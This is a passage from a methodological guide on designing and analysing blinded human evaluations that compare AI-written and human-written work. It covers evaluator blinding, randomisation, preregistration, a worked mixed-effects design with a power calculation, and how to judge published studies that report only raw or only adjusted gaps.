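Evaluators should not know which agent produced each piece of work. Researchers can also remove incidental clues, such as formatting, if they do it to every agent's work. In *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024) used separate groups of evaluators to test how much such details matter. More than 3,000 people scored short texts by humans, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, an early chatbot. One group saw the original texts, a second saw them with corrected grammar, and a third knew that AI might have written some and guessed which. Correcting the grammar did not change the scores. The third group gave lower scores to texts they believed were by AI, but they recognized only 61% of GPT-4's texts and 37% of Bard's, and GPT-4's texts still scored much higher than the others.

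Having a separate group guess which work is by AI is worth copying, because it gives the main evaluators no reason to look for signs of AI. A study that can recruit only one group can ask for the guesses after all the scoring is finished.

Researchers should randomize the order of outputs for each evaluator so that fatigue and changing standards affect all agents alike. Before seeing any scores, they should register the main outcome, the regression, the unit for clustering, the rule for excluding evaluators, and the main comparisons. *Too Late to Prune* shows why the last item matters, since the p-value for its main comparison rose from 0.018 to 0.048 after the registered correction for eight comparisons.

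The report should show the raw and adjusted gaps side by side, with the number of evaluators who scored both agents in each pair. Researchers can also publish a data file with one row per score and anonymous codes for the evaluator and the output, so that readers can run analyses the researchers left out.

Sensitivity tests should cover choices that could reasonably have been made differently. Leaving out one evaluator at a time, and then one output at a time, shows whether the result depends on a single person or a single exceptional story. Changing the weights can matter more than either. In *Too Late to Prune*, the gap is 0.361 when each team counts once but 0.481 when each proposal counts once, because teams submitted different numbers of proposals. Both figures are valid, but the first describes the average team and the second the average proposal. Researchers should decide which average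 their claim is about before seeing the figures.

### A plan with 360 scores

Suppose a researcher wants to compare stories by humans, a plain AI and an expert AI. Each agent writes one story for each of 20 prompts, which makes 60 stories. Thirty evaluators each score 12 stories, four from each agent, which gives 360 scores, or six per story.

To assign the stories, the researcher shuffles the 20 prompts and divides them into five sets of four. Five evaluators take one set each and read all three agents' stories for those prompts, in random order. Repeating this with a new shuffle for each group of five evaluators gives every story six scores. Two evaluators from different groups share 2.4 stories on average. Two from the same group share none, but they are linked through evaluators in other groups.

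In words, the regression is:

score = evaluator's constant + gap for the agent + evaluator's own taste for that agent + prompt + position in the session + the story's own deviation + noise

In symbols, with humans as the reference,

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + (\beta_P + g_{Pi})P_j + (\beta_E + g_{Ei})E_j + \lambda_{t(j)} + \kappa r_{ij} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *P* and *E* are dummies for the plain and expert AI, *t(j)* is the story's prompt and *r* is its position from 1 to 12. The evaluator and prompt constants are fixed effects, while *g* and *u* are random effects.

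| Term | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| α, evaluator's constant | Harsh evaluators scoring more of one agent's work |
| β, gap from humans | Nothing; these are the two estimates |
| g, evaluator's own taste | Too small a standard error when people disagree about an agent |
| λ, prompt | One agent's scores coming from easier prompts |
| κr, position | A steady drift in standards during the session |
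| u, story's deviation | Counting six scores of one story as six stories |
| e, noise | Treating a momentary lapse as a lasting opinion |

If all 360 scores arrive, α and λ don't change the gaps. Plain averages, a fixed-effects regression and the mixed model all give the same gaps, apart from small adjustments for position. The constants are there in case scores are missing. For example, suppose five evaluators score a point lower than the rest and skip the expert AI's stories because they are long. They gave 20 of the 120 human scores, so their harshness lowers the human average by 20/120, or 0.17 points. It doesn't lower the expert AI's average, because they scored none of its stories. The raw gap is therefore 0.17 points too favorable to the expert AI, and the evaluator constants remove this error.

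The constants can't correct the estimate if those five people skipped the stories because they disliked them.

To see what the plan can detect, take the variances from the earlier example: 0.5 between stories (here, after allowing for the prompt), 0.1 for evaluators' tastes and 1 for the residual. The variance of a gap between two agents is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{20} + \frac{2 \times 0.1}{30} + \frac{2 \times 1}{120} = 0.073$$

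so the standard error is 0.27. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

| Stories per agent | Evaluators | Scores | Standard error | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 360 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 60 | 720 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 30 | 360 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Doubling the number of stories helps more than doubling the number of evaluators, and it requires no extra scores, while doubling the evaluators requires another 360. With 40 stories per agent, each story gets three scores instead of six. This is better for comparing agents but worse if the researcher also wants to rank individual stories. A team that expects a gap of about 0.3 points should not run any of these three versions.

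### Reading a paper with only one estimate

Many papers report either a raw gap or an adjusted one, but not both. By looking at which evaluators scored which work, a reader can often work out how much the missing version would matter.

In a balanced design, where every evaluator scores the same mix of AI and human work, a linear regression with evaluator constants would give the same gap between the two as the raw averages, so the reader only needs to check for missing scores. If random assignment gave evaluators different mixes, the regression and raw gaps may differ a little. If evaluators chose which outputs to score or joined partway through, the raw gap may be biased. The bias is at most the share of AI scores that would have to come from different evaluators to match the mix of evaluators for human work, multiplied by the difference between the harshest and most lenient evaluators.

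When a paper gives only the number of evaluators, it helps to consider the worst case, in which each agent had different evaluators. The median in Mei and colleagues' survey was three evaluators. If the same three people scored all the agents, their severity cancels out when the agents are compared. If each agent had its own three, and severity has a standard deviation of one point, the panels' average scores would typically differ by 0.8 points by chance.

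If a study reports only an adjusted gap, that gap may be based on the few people who scored both agents, so their number matters more than the size of the panel. If the gap comes from an ordered logit, its size also depends on how much the evaluators differed, so the reader should look for average scores in points.

The research projects that Si and colleagues had people carry out are a useful test case. The main comparisons of finished projects have no evaluator constants. The evaluators reviewed about three projects each, on their preferred topics and without knowing the source, so severity could differ between the two groups mostly by chance. In the earlier study of the same ideas, the variance between evaluators for overall quality was 1.07. With 85 reviews of human ideas and 96 of AI ideas, differences in severity would typically shift the gap by

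$$\sqrt{1.07\left(\frac{1}{85} + \frac{1}{96}\right)} = 0.15$$

points. The human ideas led by 0.59 points when each review counted separately, so an unlucky draw of harsh evaluators is unlikely to explain the whole lead. The small number of ideas, only 43, is a more serious problem.
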